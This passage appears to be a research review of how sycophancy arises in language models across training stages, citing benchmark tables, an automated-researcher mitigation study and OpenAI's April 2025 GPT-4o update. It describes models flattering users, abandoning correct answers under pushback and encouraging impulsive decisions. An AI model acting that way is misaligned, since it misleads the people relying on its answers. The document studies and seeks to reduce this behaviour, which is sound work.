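A saturating preference loss could not prevent sycophancy that a model had learned before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sycophancy three open models with public checkpoints had already learned by that point. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, the Perez benchmark measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures flattering or evasive responses to requests for advice and similar prompts. All scores are percentages.

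| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
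| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards usually have a maximum, which doesn't seem to have prevented the increase.

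The 92% figure understates some changes. On the Perez benchmark, a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%. Measured from that level, Tülu 3's sycophancy after fine-tuning was 83% of what it was after preference training. Preference training also nearly halved how often the model disagreed with users, from 15.2% to 8.0%. ELEPHANT's score includes emotional validation, which Li and colleagues would count as sycophantic only if it made the answer less sound.

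Preference training may also have contributed indirectly, because frontier models that had gone through it wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues could not trace any such influence because the models' developers don't publish how they trained them.

The type of challenge explains much of the difference between these results and the jump from 12.5% to 31.6% that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3. When the user named a specific wrong option, the fine-tuned model already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO could barely raise the rate. DPO had its large effect when the user only objected. Both papers found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer. Tülu 3's preference data came from many different models. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs from the large and small Qwen models, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose from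 11.4% after fine-tuning to 27.0%.

### Objective against data

An August 2026 result seems to point the other way, towards the training objective. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods that reduce problems such as sycophancy. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, they restricted which methods the agents could use. The score measures what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the best method closed, combined over several sycophancy benchmarks.

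| Allowed methods | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data the agents could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| No restriction on the objective | 26.4% |

The KL term trains the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, for example by giving the same answer whether or not the user has stated an opinion. The best unrestricted method also altered the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic before the model learned from it.

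Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. Their combined score exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it is a geometric mean, which one poor result pulls down sharply. On a benchmark about giving feedback, fine-tuning alone closed 37% to 41% of the gap, compared with 68% for the unrestricted method. On a benchmark about personal conflicts, it closed only 1% to 2%, compared with 33%. The researchers ran each restriction only once and didn't check these methods on a held-out benchmark.

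The experiment doesn't isolate a preference loss, so it can't show whether saturation helps. The KL term is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the copy's, so it has a finite optimum, whereas fine-tuning on a written answer keeps pushing that answer's probability towards 1. This difference could explain part of the KL term's advantage, but the KL term also trains the model on a probability for every alternative word, which is much more information than a single answer contains.

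The findings of Yang and colleagues don't really conflict with this, because they studied where sycophancy comes from, not how to remove it, and a later objective can reduce a habit that earlier data created. The results of Blank and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because swapping the teachers in their experiment changed sycophancy far more than switching from fine-tuning to DPO did. However, Chen and colleagues didn't allow their agents to use answers from a stronger model, so their comparison provides little evidence about how much the choice of teacher matters.

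### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model followed a change to the reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

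This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias towards agreement is strongest when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, as they do with thumbs ratings. The update also passed OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

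The episode shows that post-training can make a particular model much more sycophantic, even if preference training adds little sycophancy on average. Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since preference training lowered some scores and raised others. OpenAI describes one reward signal that restrained sycophancy and another that probably encouraged it.

When separate signals conflict, capping one of them can work better than capping the total. Suppose the primary signal gives a correction 2 points and a flattering answer 0, while user ratings give the correction 0 and the flattering answer 3. The flattering answer wins 3 to 2. Capping the total at 2 produces a tie, but capping the user ratings at 1 makes the correction win 2 to 1. Halving the weight on user ratings would also make the correction win, 2 to 1.5, but a high enough rating could still outweigh the primary signal.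 With the cap, a flattering answer couldn't get more than 1 point from user ratings, however popular it was.
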